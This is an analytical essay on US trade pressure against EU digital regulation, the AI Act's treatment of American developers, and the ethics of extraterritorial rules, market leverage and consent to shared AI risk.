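The Hill reported that in late August Trump threatened extra tariffs and limits on chip sales against countries with "discriminatory" digital rules or taxes. He claimed that such rules gave "a complete pass to China's largest Tech Companies" (quoted by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, 2026). For AI, the chip threat is arguably more serious than the tariffs. Europe can sell its steel elsewhere, but it has no other source for most of its advanced AI chips, and the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models showed how abruptly the US government can cut off a supply.

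Trump threatened a Section 301 case after the Commission fined Google about $3.5 billion in September for breaking antitrust rules (Fortnam, 2025, *Trump threatens EU with Section 301 case over Google, Apple fines*). Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the United States impose tariffs and other sanctions on countries whose trade practices it finds unjustifiable, unreasonable or discriminatory.

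Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, visited Brussels with Greer in November and said the United States would reduce its 50% duty on European steel and aluminium if the EU softened its digital rules, according to *US to cut steel tariffs only if EU agrees* (Corlin, 2025). They also complained that the EU often sets the thresholds in these rules so that the rules affect almost only American companies (Eunews, 2025).

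In December the EU fined Elon Musk's social network X €120 million under the DSA. The US Trade Representative's office then named nine European companies as possible targets for fees or restrictions (TMTPost's *U.S. Threatens to Use 'Every Tool' Against EU Digital Tax*). One was the French AI developer Mistral (Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*). Mistral had nothing to do with X's fine and had asked the EU to delay the AI Act. But such threats give companies a reason to lobby their own governments, as Airbus did over the EU's airline emissions scheme in 2012.

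On 23 December the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, including Thierry Breton, who had overseen both the DSA and the AI Act as a European commissioner. It accused them of pressing American platforms to censor Americans.

### Four sets of objections

The American complaints about European technology law differ a good deal, and so does their relevance to AI, although Trump often talks about them as one campaign.

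| Subject | Main rules | American complaint | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Digital Markets Act (DMA), antitrust law | Thresholds and fines single out American firms | Steel tariffs, threats of a Section 301 case |
| Content | DSA | Europeans are censoring Americans | Visa bans |
| Tax | National digital services taxes | Foreign governments take revenue from the American tax base | Threat of 100% tariffs in June 2026 |
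| AI | AI Act and its Code of Practice | Heavy regulation will slow the industry | Speeches and lobbying |

Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* reported the June tariff threat against EU countries planning new digital services taxes. Most of these taxes would be national laws, so the European Commission couldn't withdraw them. The law firm Steptoe judges in *The EU's Upcoming Tech Sovereignty Regulations Could Further Disrupt US-EU Trade Negotiations* that the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act worry the United States most.

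The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) puts special duties on "gatekeepers", a few very large platforms. Of the first seven companies that the European Commission named as gatekeepers, five have their headquarters in the United States. The others are ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, and Booking.com, which is based in Amsterdam but has an American parent. So Trump was wrong that China's largest companies get a complete pass. The complaint about thresholds has some basis in the DMA, but that doesn't show that the AI Act has the same fault.

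### Did the United States open the investigation it announced?

In July 2026, 25 members of the House of Representatives asked Trump for a Section 301 investigation to cover the DMA and the DSA (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). On 23 July the Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA for favouring its own search services and for stopping app developers from steering customers to offers outside its Play Store.

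In his response, USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026), Greer attacked the fine, two other DMA measures against Google, and a state-backed loan to Airbus, but did not mention the AI Act. He wrote that real dialogue was possible only "during a ceasefire".

Trump announced the next day that the United States would "immediately initiate" a Section 301 investigation. Superville and Binkley (2026) reported in *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices* that he named Google, Apple, Meta and Amazon and predicted a large tariff and the complete reversal of the fines.

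The US Trade Representative (USTR) opens a Section 301 case with a formal notice that defines the practices under investigation and invites comments; a post on social media doesn't open one. These notices are specific. The one on Brazil, included in USTR's official list, *Section 301 Investigations*, covers digital trade and electronic payments along with ethanol, corruption and illegal deforestation. That case has led to measures against Brazil, and in November 2026 the office was asking for comments on changing them (USTR, 2026).

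Greer's office had probably not published a notice on European digital rules as of early December, and whether it ever did is unconfirmed. Hallam (2026), in *Trump threatens EU with tariff probe over Google, tech fines*, treated the July post as a threat to open a case. According to TTNews' *Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google fine*, a new investigation would likely take months, but Trump could revive a dormant one on digital services taxes from his first term. In October Washington was still telling the EU that it would not lower tariffs on steel and some other goods unless Brussels softened its enforcement of the DMA, according to a Politico report quoted by Penfrat (2026).

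A different Section 301 case, about manufacturing rather than digital rules, did advance. In November Greer found that 14 economies, including the EU, had too much manufacturing capacity, and he proposed a 15% tariff on EU goods. Comments on the proposal close on 5 January 2027, according to Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026). The Commission rejected the finding and told Washington to respect the 15% cap agreed at Turnberry, as Gaveas (2026) reported in *Κομισιόν προς ΗΠΑ*.

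As announced, the digital investigation was about fines on large platforms. The Commission couldn't yet fine anyone over a general-purpose model, because that power took effect nine days after Trump's post. But Greer could still include the AI Act in a Section 301 notice without first proving that it discriminates, because the statute allows a practice to be "unreasonable" without breaking any treaty.

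The formal status of the case may also matter less than it seems. The United States imposed its steel tariffs on national security grounds and then offered to lower them in exchange for softer digital rules. It could do the same with a tariff based on factory capacity.

### Does the AI Act discriminate against American developers?

The argument that the Act is costly and discriminatory comes more from ITIF than from officials. ITIF campaigns against much technology regulation and receives funding from technology companies, which is a reason to check its figures but not to dismiss them.

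In *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, written for ITIF, Nagrath (2026) counts 12 developers whose models have probably crossed the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. Seven are American and one is European. American chatbots also account for more than 95% of European chatbot traffic. She concludes that American companies will bear a disproportionate share of the Act's costs.

American companies will probably bear most of the burden of the EU AI Act, but the Act has no rules that single them out. Its safety duties apply to models above a threshold of computing operations, wherever the developer is based. Mistral, in Paris, has the same duties as OpenAI for any such model, and DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, would too if it offered one in the EU.

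A neutral text doesn't settle the matter, because a legislature can choose a neutral-looking test that happens to catch only foreigners. Trade law recognises this. Under the WTO's agreement on services, a country that has promised equal treatment can break that promise with identical rules if they shift competition in favour of its own companies. So it helps to ask whether the AI Act's threshold catches more American companies than the makeup of the industry would predict. Nagrath's own figures allow a rough check. She cites counts of 40 foundation models from the United States, 14 from China and 3 from Europe in 2024:

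American share of those models: 40 ÷ (40 + 14 + 3) = 70%  
American share of developers above the threshold: 7 ÷ 12 = 58%

The comparison is loose because one figure counts models and the other counts developers, but it gives no sign that the threshold singles out Americans. The threshold also has a rationale unrelated to nationality, since more training computation tends to make a model more capable and so more dangerous. During the negotiations in late 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to weaken the rules on these models, partly to protect European start-ups such as Mistral, which suggests they expected the rules to burden European companies too.

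Nagrath's other complaint is that the Act bases fines on a company's worldwide turnover, so unrelated businesses can increase them. She gives Microsoft as an example, with projected AI revenue of $13 billion, or 4.6% of its total revenue. But she cites the 7% maximum for banned uses rather than the 3% for general-purpose models, which changes the comparison:

| | Maximum fine for Microsoft | Compared with its AI revenue |
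|---|---|---|
| At 7% (banned uses) | $19.7 billion | 152% |
| At 3% (general-purpose models) | $8.45 billion | 65% |

Nagrath has a point even at the lower rate. The $13 billion includes revenue from infrastructure that the Act doesn't regulate, so the maximum fine could still exceed what Microsoft earns from models alone. But a European conglomerate would face the same formula, and the €15 million alternative is harshest on small companies, which outnumber giants in Europe. There is also a good reason to count worldwide turnover, since a fine based only on European AI revenue might be too small to deter Microsoft.

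Nagrath doesn't estimate what compliance itself costs. The safety duties may add only a modest cost for a leading American developer, because California's SB 53 and the developer's own policies already require much of the work.

None of this answers a different objection, that even an impartial European rule intrudes on Americans' right to govern themselves.

### Does China gain?

Nagrath also argues that the Act helps China. Chinese chatbots have 0.03% of the European market, so their developers pay little for compliance and can spend the money they save on research or on expanding in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia. She reports that 2% of companies in Germany that use AI rely on DeepSeek, while more than 76% rely on American models.

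The figures are weak evidence for that conclusion. Chinese developers spend little on compliance in Europe because they sell little there, and the American companies that pay for compliance also earn the revenue. Much of the cost is also fixed, so a company with millions of European customers can spread the cost of a testing programme over all of them, while a Chinese newcomer would have to pay for one before it had earned anything. The Act may therefore protect American companies from Chinese competition within Europe.

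The American objection is stronger when it concerns enforcement. Google and Microsoft have offices, staff and bank accounts in Europe, so the Commission can collect a fine from them. DeepSeek had no EU office when Italy blocked its app, and people could still download the model. If the Commission fines only the companies it can reach, companies with the same duties will be treated unequally in practice. Chinese developers also publish their models' weights more often than American ones do, and the Act excuses many open-source models from some of the paperwork. However, the Commission sent its first information requests to companies in Asia as well as the United States and Europe, so it has not openly exempted anyone.

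### The Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that postponed part of the AI Act, is the best-known evidence that American pressure worked. The Commission proposed it, along with changes to European privacy law, on 19 November 2025, five days before Lutnick and Greer arrived in Brussels. Eunews wrote that the package "winks at US multinationals". American technology companies had supported the delay, and some European lawmakers and civil society groups said it was meant to appease Washington, but the Commission strongly denied this (razomua.media's *U.S. demands EU loosen digital rules in exchange for lifting tariffs*).

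The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, three days after Trump announced his investigation, but the EU had finished writing it by then. It treated the parts of the Act very differently:

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
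| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The amendment would be an odd concession to Washington. The companies with the most to fear from the AI Office are American, and they got no delay. The Commission had even proposed expanding the AI Office's role to include supervising many products that developers build on their own general-purpose models. The amendment also left unchanged the DMA and the DSA, the two laws American officials complained about most. American companies do benefit from the delay for high-risk uses, since they supply much of that software, but so do the European employers, hospitals and manufacturers that would have had to comply.

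Europeans had their own reasons to want the delay. The standards bodies were late with the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply, and many member states had not appointed their supervisory authorities on time. In early July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. In September, former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi called for a pause on the high-risk rules. His 2024 report on European competitiveness had become the Commission's main economic guide.

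The timing is still a little awkward for the Commission, because a spokesman ruled out any pause in July 2025 and it proposed one four months later. Trump's August threat came in between, but so did Draghi's speech and further delay to the standards. The EU would probably have postponed the high-risk duties even without American pressure, because companies had no agreed way to comply with them. American pressure may have made the decision easier or the delay longer.

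Something similar happened with European laws on companies' supply chains. Euronews' *EU pushes back as US revives trade pressure on bloc* (2026) reports that the EU cut those laws back under pressure from businesses, and that Washington complained the cuts didn't go far enough. Because European industry and the American government both wanted the laws cut back, it's hard to say which of them brought about the change.

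### "Not up for negotiation"

The Commission's public answer has hardly changed. Teresa Ribera, its competition chief, said in November 2025 that the digital rulebook was "not up for negotiation" (Bloomberg's *EU Rejects US Demand to Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025)). The next month, the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, defended the rules as "democratically adopted" (Bloomberg's *EU Pushes Back Against US Effort to Change Bloc's Tech Rules* (2025)). After Greer's office named the nine companies, a Commission spokesman replied that the rules "apply equally and fairly to all companies", LexisNexis reported. In April 2026 Šefčovič still refused any concession on legislation but said "we are ready to talk", according to Euronews (2026).

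A promise about legislation leaves room to bargain over enforcement, and Washington's requests have mostly concerned enforcement. The Commission can leave a law unchanged and still delay a case, reduce a fine or settle for a promise. It seems to have delayed a case at least once. In September 2025 it held back its antitrust fine on Google after Šefčovič raised questions, while Europe was waiting for the United States to cut its car tariffs, according to a Reuters report cited by The Hill. The head of Germany's Monopolies Commission warned that competition policy must not become "a pawn of the Trump administration", Gizmodo reported. The Commission imposed the fine within days.

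The two sides have also been holding talks on the DMA, which Greer said in April 2026 were the first ever, as quoted in ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026). The fine the Commission imposed in July 2026 was about $1 billion, well below the DMA's maximum of 10% of worldwide turnover, which would be about $40 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet. Regulators rarely go near the maximum, so the amount alone is poor evidence that the Commission was being cautious.

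However, the Commission fined Google twice and X once in under a year, each time after an American warning. The United States renewed its demand in October 2026, which also suggests that it had not got what it wanted.

The Commission has not visibly retreated on general-purpose AI. Its powers took effect on schedule, and the AI Office sent its first requests for information three weeks later. Those requests were gentle. Fear of tariffs could explain that, but a small staff and the Commission's stated preference for technical talks could explain it equally well.

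If American pressure affects the AI Act, it will probably discourage the Commission from opening some cases, which outsiders would have trouble detecting. The best evidence would come from comparing similar cases. If the Commission fined Mistral for a missing training-data summary but only held a meeting with Meta over the same omission, American pressure would be the most likely reason.

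## Whether foreign rules wrong developers and the public of their home country

Even if a European rule treats American and European developers alike, it comes from a legislature that Americans cannot vote out. The Heartland Institute, a conservative and libertarian policy organisation in the United States, thinks this is wrong in itself. Its 2025 study of the AI Act is subtitled "An Extraterritorial Incursion on Americans' Inalienable Rights", according to Hackney in *EU AI Act Enforcement Puts American Tech Companies on Notice*. Jack McPherrin, a Heartland analyst, says that decisions about American AI should "remain accountable to Americans".

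### Living under somebody else's law

Heartland objects to the Brussels effect. If an American company applies the AI Act's rules worldwide, someone in Ohio uses a product that was partly shaped by European legislators she can't vote against. Donald Kendal, also of Heartland, wrote in The Washington Times (2025) that the most comprehensive AI regulations come from Brussels and not from anyone "accountable to the American people". He urged conservatives who want no AI regulation to write American rules instead of letting Europe set them.

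Chris Talgo, in RedState's *Europe Has No Business Regulating American AI* (2025), adds that the Act's treatment of manipulation and misinformation threatens free speech. The First Amendment would stop Congress from imposing many limits on what a chatbot may say. If a developer makes its chatbot more cautious everywhere to satisfy European regulators, Americans lose access to answers that their own government could not lawfully have restricted.

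Heartland overstates the Act's reach. Kendal writes that the Act regulates any version of a model that might reach a European user, "even accidentally". The Act does cover some foreign systems whose output people use in the EU, but its preamble refers to output intended for use there, and the duties on general-purpose models depend on placing the model on the EU market. This correction doesn't answer the complaint, though, because the leading American developers do sell in Europe.

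The legal scholar Evan Criddle argues in *Extraterritoriality's Empire* that under international law, every national public has a right to determine the laws that govern it on its own territory, and that foreign laws violate this right when they impose norms the public has not freely endorsed. Good intentions don't excuse the violation, because a people with a kind foreign ruler still doesn't govern itself. Criddle makes exceptions for a state regulating its own citizens abroad and for a state enforcing norms that the foreign public has accepted, for example by treaty. Neither exception covers the AI Act's safety duties, because American developers are not European citizens and the United States has joined no treaty that contains those duties.

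The all-subjected principle leads to a similar result without any international law. Abizadeh (2010), in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion*, argues that a law is democratically legitimate only if everyone subject to it has a say in it. The AI Act arguably fails that condition for an OpenAI engineer in San Francisco who has to document a training run. The woman in Ohio, whose only complaint is that somebody changed the product, arguably isn't owed a say, because the Act doesn't require her to do anything.

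Many people would say she deserves a voice anyway, but that relies on the all-affected principle, which would also give Germans a voice in American AI policy. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) find serious difficulties even in the best account of what it means to be subject to a law, and suggest treating the all-subjected principle as part of the all-affected principle. That would weaken Heartland's position, which depends on counting the Americans whom European rules affect and leaving out the Europeans whom American AI affects.

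### A condition the company can decline

Defenders of the AI Act can reply to the engineer that market access is an offer OpenAI may decline. Whether this reply works depends on how an offer differs from a threat, which the philosopher Robert Nozick analysed in his 1969 essay *Coercion*.

Nozick compared a proposal with a baseline, which is what would be expected to happen without it. He called it a threat if what the recipient does would then turn out worse than in the baseline, and an offer if it would turn out better. But there can be more than one baseline. Suppose a slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain job. This is an offer compared with an ordinary day, but a threat compared with what the owner morally ought to do. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient prefers, so he counted the proposal as a threat.

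That test gives an odd result for trade. OpenAI sold ChatGPT in Europe before the Act's duties applied and would presumably prefer to continue as before, so the Act would count as a threat. Any new safety standard would also count as a threat to a toymaker who already sells in Europe. *Coercion* (2026), an ethics handout, explains a related criticism by Harry Frankfurt with the example of a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than they expected, but he has only made them a worse offer.

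According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Alan Wertheimer thought that several baselines were useful for telling threats from offers, and that the choice depends on what is at issue. Here the issue is whether the EU is taking away something the developer has a right to. A developer has no general right to sell to Germans, but the EU has made promises to foreign sellers in trade agreements, including equal treatment for many services. The EU keeps those promises if it shuts out a model for failing a safety test that Mistral's models also have to pass, but if it shuts out OpenAI to help Mistral, it breaks a promise and the condition becomes a threat. Calling a market-access rule an offer therefore doesn't settle whether it is fair, which depends partly on its terms.

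The argument also works only for companies that can avoid the rules by staying out of the regulator's market. Clearview had already stopped serving British organisations when the British regulator fined it. A laboratory in California that uses a model only internally isn't trying to sell it, so the Commission can't describe the duties it might impose on internal models as conditions of sale. In these cases regulators need another justification, such as harm to people in their own jurisdictions.

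### Do closed borders coerce the people outside?

A market that a state can close is a kind of border, and philosophers disagree about whether borders coerce outsiders. Abizadeh argued in 2008 that they do, and that foreigners therefore have a right to take part in deciding how a state controls its borders. David Miller replied in *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* (2010) that border controls prevent people from doing something without coercing them. Mendoza (2020), in *Crimmigration and the Ethics of Migration*, explains that prevention stops non-citizens from doing one specific thing, such as entering, and leaves their other options open.

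Abizadeh retells one of Miller's examples, in which Jane says she won't join Peter for dinner if he picks a particular Thai restaurant. Peter can eat there alone or go somewhere else, and nobody has coerced him. Abizadeh changes the example so that Jane threatens to kill or imprison Peter if he goes there. Peter can still eat at any other restaurant, but Jane is plainly coercing him. Abizadeh concludes that a threat of physical force takes away someone's independence even if it leaves them plenty of good options.

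On Miller's view, closing the European market to OpenAI is prevention, because the company remains free to sell elsewhere. But Miller also thinks laws that require people to take particular actions need democratic justification. A developer that enters the EU market has to write reports, run tests and, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative. The EU can answer that these duties bind only companies that chose to enter its market.

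Abizadeh's argument applies less well to the AI Act than to border control. A border guard can physically stop a migrant, while developers of general-purpose models who break the Act risk fines and the loss of the European market. Nobody will arrest an engineer in San Francisco for skipping a European safety test. The EU could use force to collect a fine from a company's property in Europe, but that is very different from physically threatening a person.

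Abizadeh says that people can accept a broader claim, that everyone has a right to take part in making the laws they are subject to, without accepting his account of coercion. But if that right extends to everyone who sells in Europe, toymakers in China should have a vote on European toy standards, which hardly anyone defends. It seems more reasonable that foreign sellers are owed a chance to object and an answer, but not a share in the final decision.

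### When leaving would ruin the company

Some developers may be unable to refuse the EU's terms. Suppose a company takes in 10 billion euros a year, with 15% of that from the EU, and spends 9 billion, nearly all of it on training and computing that it would need anyway. Its yearly result, in billions of euros, would be:

Staying: 10 − 9 = 1  
Leaving: 8.5 − 9 = −0.5

Leaving would turn the company's profit into a loss, so it has to accept almost any terms that cost less than 1.5 billion. Philosophers have debated a similar question about work. *Coercive Wage Offers* considers whether employers coerce people who have no decent alternative by offering them a low wage.

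A company that leaves Europe is in a better position than such a worker, because it can shrink, find new investors or raise its prices elsewhere, while a person without wages may go hungry. The EU also didn't make the company dependent on European customers. The company planned its spending assuming it would have them, and nobody owes it those customers.

Dependence still matters, because it makes unfair terms hard to resist. A baker who sells most of his bread to one hotel has to bake what the hotel wants. The hotel does nothing wrong by asking for less salt, but it would be abusing its position if it told him how to vote. Likewise, the larger a regulator's market, the more careful the regulator should be to keep its conditions close to what the product does to people in that market. A condition on how OpenAI treats its office cleaners in Texas would be hard to defend, even if the company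 could easily afford to comply.

### What Europeans may decide for themselves

Europeans have the same right to self-government that Criddle claims for Americans. In *Extraterritoriality and Self-Determination*, on Transnational Litigation Blog, William Dodge objects that Criddle considers only the people a law restrains and overlooks the people it protects. Foreign companies that fix prices and foreign hackers who interfere in elections limit another public's ability to run its own economy and government. Dodge thinks that public may regulate what happens abroad because its interests extend beyond its borders. He accepts that one public's right to self-determination may then conflict with another's.

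No such conflict arises if a developer makes a separate version for Europe. If German law requires a chatbot to identify itself as a machine and the company shows the notice only in Germany, Germans have decided what companies may sell to Germans, and the chatbot stays the same for users in Ohio. If Americans could veto that rule, they would be governing the German market, just as Heartland objects to Europeans governing the American one. Even Criddle accepts that the EU may keep hazardous chemicals and contaminated food off its market.

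He is more worried about rules that spread abroad. The more power the EU has over other countries through the Brussels effect, he writes, the closer its product standards come to foreign rule in practice. He wants the EU to work with other governments on their reasonable objections, but he doesn't conclude that it must give up the standards.

### Who is responsible for changes in America?

The EU can say that it never asked for any change in America and that the company chose to sell the same model everywhere. American companies make many product decisions without asking their users, and people don't usually call that foreign rule.

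This argument is convincing when a separate version is cheap. If a developer could switch off the European notice for Americans at almost no cost but shows it to them anyway, that is the company's own decision. But suppose the EU requires a developer to leave part of the web out of its training data. Using the smaller dataset for everyone would cost the company 100 million euros in sales outside the EU, while training a second model would cost 2 billion. The company could legally train two models, but everybody involved knows it won't. The EU is then at least partly responsible for what Americans get, because its rule led to the change and an official could have predicted that it would.

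The EU's responsibility is greater if it wanted the worldwide effect. The Council welcomed the prospect of setting a global standard, so the EU can't reasonably disclaim the consequences. Siegmann and Anderljung concluded that because the rules are likely to spread, designing them well "becomes a matter of global importance".

However, a government can be responsible for an effect without needing permission to cause it. When California tightened its car standards, drivers in other states got different cars, but they didn't gain a vote in California. The woman in Ohio also keeps her vote for Congress, which could require developers to offer Americans a model trained on the full dataset. Congress could still do this under the European rule, though it would be more expensive because somebody would have to pay for the second model. This is an important difference from colonial rule, Criddle's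 comparison, because colonial subjects could not pass a law to overrule the governor.

### Export controls and the blocking statute

Defenders of European rules often point out that the United States also applies its rules abroad. Its *foreign direct product rule* requires an American licence for certain goods made abroad with American technology or software. In 2020 the government used the rule against Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. TSMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker, stopped supplying Huawei that September because its factories in Taiwan relied on American equipment. Neither Taiwanese workers nor Chinese customers could vote for the officials in Washington who stopped the sales. In 2022 the United States extended the rule to advanced AI chips for China.

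The American rule goes further than the AI Act's model duties in one respect, because a chipmaker can need an American licence for a sale made entirely outside the United States. American officials could reply that nobody has to use American equipment, but if being able to decline a condition justifies the American rule, it also supports the AI Act's duties.

Europeans have been inconsistent too. In 1996 the United States passed a law that let Americans sue foreign companies for using property that Cuba had confiscated, and another that penalised foreign companies for investing in Iranian and Libyan oil. The EU responded that November with its *blocking statute*, which forbids European companies to comply with the listed American laws and lets them sue to recover losses those laws cause. Its preamble states that applying such laws extraterritorially violates international law. In 2018 the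 EU extended the statute to the American sanctions on Iran that President Trump was restoring, but the French oil company Total left Iran anyway because it had too much business in the United States to risk a penalty there.

The EU can distinguish the AI Act from the Cuba law, which punished European companies for dealings with Cuba unrelated to the American market, because the Act concerns models on sale in Europe. That is a fair defence of most of the Act, but a weaker one of recital 106, which applies European copyright rules to copying that a company does in California.

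None of this shows that either side is right. If it is wrong to govern people who have no vote, American export controls are also wrong, but they don't excuse foreign rules that do the same. They do make the American government less credible when it objects to such rules. But people who never supported those controls have the same complaint, such as an engineer who voted against the administration or a Canadian developer whose government has no comparable rule. The charge of inconsistency doesn't apply to Criddle, who condemns American antitrust and counterterrorism laws on the same grounds as European privacy law.

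A government's inconsistency matters more in law than in ethics. According to Transnational Litigation Blog, customary international law comes largely from what states do and accept as lawful. Dodge finds ample state practice supporting jurisdiction based on effects, so he thinks Criddle is describing the law as Criddle would like it to be. A government that has long relied on effects to regulate foreigners can hardly argue in court that no government may do so. This gives the EU a good legal answer to Washington, but it doesn't settle whether the practice is fair.

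### A hearing for people without a vote

The legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti proposes that states owe foreigners some duties, but not a vote. In *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2013), he compares states to families in a crowded high-rise with about two hundred apartments, where nobody can move out. Each family still runs its own home, but it can't ignore the neighbours. In a summary for *AJIL Symposium* (2013), he writes that states therefore have to consider foreigners' interests when they make policy, give the foreigners they affect a voice, and accommodate them when the states lose nothing by it. In a catastrophe, states may also have to accept some loss.

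These duties hold even if other states don't reciprocate, so American export controls would not release the EU from them. They also don't entitle the EU to govern others. Benvenisti says he wants to limit powerful states, not to justify intervention. He also allows governments to put their own citizens first if they have good reasons. His duties bind the United States too, which would have to consider how American AI affects people in Lisbon and Nairobi.

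Legal support for this is growing but still thin. In a 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice used the phrase "trustees of humanity". Benvenisti (2026), in *Trustees of Humanity*, argues that the opinion supports his theory by rejecting a purely domestic view of states' responsibilities. But the court used the phrase when discussing fairness between generations, which is a different issue from a Californian company's right to be heard in Brussels.

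The AI Act meets Benvenisti's standard fairly well for developers. About a thousand participants, including American companies, could comment on the Code of Practice, and the American government sent its own objections. It is much less clear that anyone spoke for American users. The Commission could improve on this with little effort by estimating how a proposed rule would affect people outside Europe and inviting them to comment. They would still have no vote, so this would not satisfy Heartland, but officials would at least have to answer their objections.

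A regulator's duty to accommodate foreigners when its own public loses nothing clearly includes accepting equivalent safeguards, which the WTO also demanded in the shrimp case. If a developer's safety report for California covers the same risks in the same depth, Europeans lose nothing when the AI Office accepts it. The Act leaves room for this, since developers may show compliance by adequate means other than the Code. Refusing such a report would suggest that the EU cared more about enforcing its own rules than about reducing the risk.

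Equal treatment matters for a similar reason. *Why Trump's Tech Defense in the EU Is an 'America First' Policy* (Thayer, 2026) accuses the EU of designing its Digital Markets Act to catch American companies. If a rule were designed that way, the EU could no longer say it was only protecting its own public.

A hearing and equal treatment are not enough if the rule has little to do with the regulator's own public. Criddle thinks unilateral action is easiest to defend when another state can't or won't stop harm that starts on its territory. A European requirement to test whether a model can break into hospital networks comes close to meeting that condition, because an attack could reach Lisbon and American federal law doesn't require the test. Americans didn't vote for the requirement, but it gives them a safer model, and Europeans have a strong reason to insist on it. Europe has a much weaker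 case for enforcing a New York newspaper's copyright opt-out against a Californian developer, since American courts and Congress can settle a dispute between two American companies.

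## Whether market leverage can stand in for consent to risk

A surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses, even though the surgeon knows far more about the odds. Her refusal protects her from the risks of the operation. Requiring consent gives her a chance to refuse, makes her refusal binding, and leaves the decision with the person who bears the risk.

A developer that dislikes European rules can stop selling in Europe, but people exposed to AI risk have no comparable way out. Even if a woman in Nairobi refuses to use a chatbot, a stranger could still use the same model to attack the hospital treating her.

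### Refusing a product and refusing a danger

Blocking a product can protect its users, as Italy's block on DeepSeek's app largely did, but it does much less against dangers that cross borders.

Suppose a model carries a 1% chance of causing a global catastrophe, and a tenth of that chance comes from its use in Europe. In percentage points:

From use in Europe: 0.1 × 1 = 0.1  
From everything else: 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

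If the EU bans the model, the risk falls from 1% to 0.9%. Europeans give up any benefits of using the model but still face nine-tenths of the original risk.

But suppose the developer wants European customers enough to adopt a safeguard that halves the whole risk. The chance of catastrophe then falls to 0.5% for people in Lisbon, Ohio and Nairobi alike, and the threat of a ban has removed five times as much risk as the ban would have.

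The threat can be worth making even if it usually fails. Let p be the probability that the developer gives in, h the share of the risk that the safeguard removes, and e the share that comes from use in Europe. If the EU carries out the ban whenever the developer refuses, the average share of the risk removed is:

p × h + (1 − p) × e

With a one-in-four chance of success, that is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.2, twice what a ban alone achieves.

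This calculation favors the case for leverage by assuming that Europeans don't switch to an equally dangerous model, and that a developer outside the European market stays as careful as before, even though it no longer has to answer the AI Office's questions. The developer also knows that a ban would deprive Europeans of a useful model while lowering their risk by a tenth of a percentage point, so it may doubt that the EU would impose one.

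Even when the threat works, nobody in Europe has had a chance to refuse the remaining 0.5% risk. If Europeans would accept at most 0.1%, they can't enforce that limit. Market leverage can lower the risk, but it doesn't give Europeans the right of refusal that a patient keeps after persuading her surgeon to use a safer method.

### Choices made by officials

Individual consent is too strict a standard for shared risks. If everyone exposed to a small danger could veto it, nobody could open a chemical plant or drive a lorry through a town. People normally accept such risks through their governments. Even an American who voted for tougher AI rules and lost has not personally consented to the risk. Defenders of the EU can therefore argue that Europeans have the usual kind of say, through their representatives.

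They have a fair case for the AI Act itself. The directly elected European Parliament and ministers from the member governments both approved it. The Commission enforces the Act's duties on models, and the Parliament can dismiss the Commission by a two-thirds vote. But many of the practical details are in the Code of Practice, over which voters have only very indirect influence.

The Act lets the AI Office invite model providers and national authorities to help draw up the Code, with support from civil society groups, academics, other companies and independent experts. About a thousand participants began work in September 2024. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs led the drafting in four working groups. They included the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, co-author of the 2022 forecast about the Brussels effect. Participants commented on three drafts,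 and the Commission and a board of member-state representatives judged the final version adequate.

Model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs. Two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in April 2025 that large developers had better access than civil society. The drafters needed the developers' help because outsiders knew little about how the companies tested their models, but the Code was meant to restrain those same companies. International observers could follow the work, but people in Nairobi had not chosen anyone to speak for them.

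Leaving the drafting to experts is compatible with delegation. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, distinguish agents, who carry out instructions, from trustees, who use their own judgment and answer for it afterwards. A judge is a trustee because nobody expects her to rule as the voters would like. Officials who write testing standards can be trustees too, as long as voters can find out what they decided and remove the people responsible.

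A bigger problem is that the officials let developers propose their own acceptable levels of risk under the Code. The AI Office can question those levels, but no European legislature has voted on whether a 1% chance of catastrophe, or any other figure, is tolerable. It is as if a patient let a relative decide about an operation, and the relative asked the surgeon to propose an acceptable risk and then checked whether the surgeon kept to it.

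Delegation also comes only from the electorate. A Portuguese voter can help replace the politicians who supervise the AI Office, but the woman in Nairobi delegated nothing to them. Neither woman delegated anything to OpenAI. Grant and Keohane point out that multinational companies, like states, acquired their power without authorisation from anyone who represents the world's people.

### Who counts as affected

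The all-affected principle would give both women a say. The political theorist Robert Goodin made an influential case for it in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). He starts from the problem that a democracy can't decide by vote who may vote, because it would first need to know who takes part in that vote. According to a reader's notes on the article (2021), he then argues that if nations seem a natural answer because neighbours affect one another's lives, the effects are what matter, and they cross borders. A country's fishing quota, for example, binds only its own fishermen but affects foreign fishermen too.

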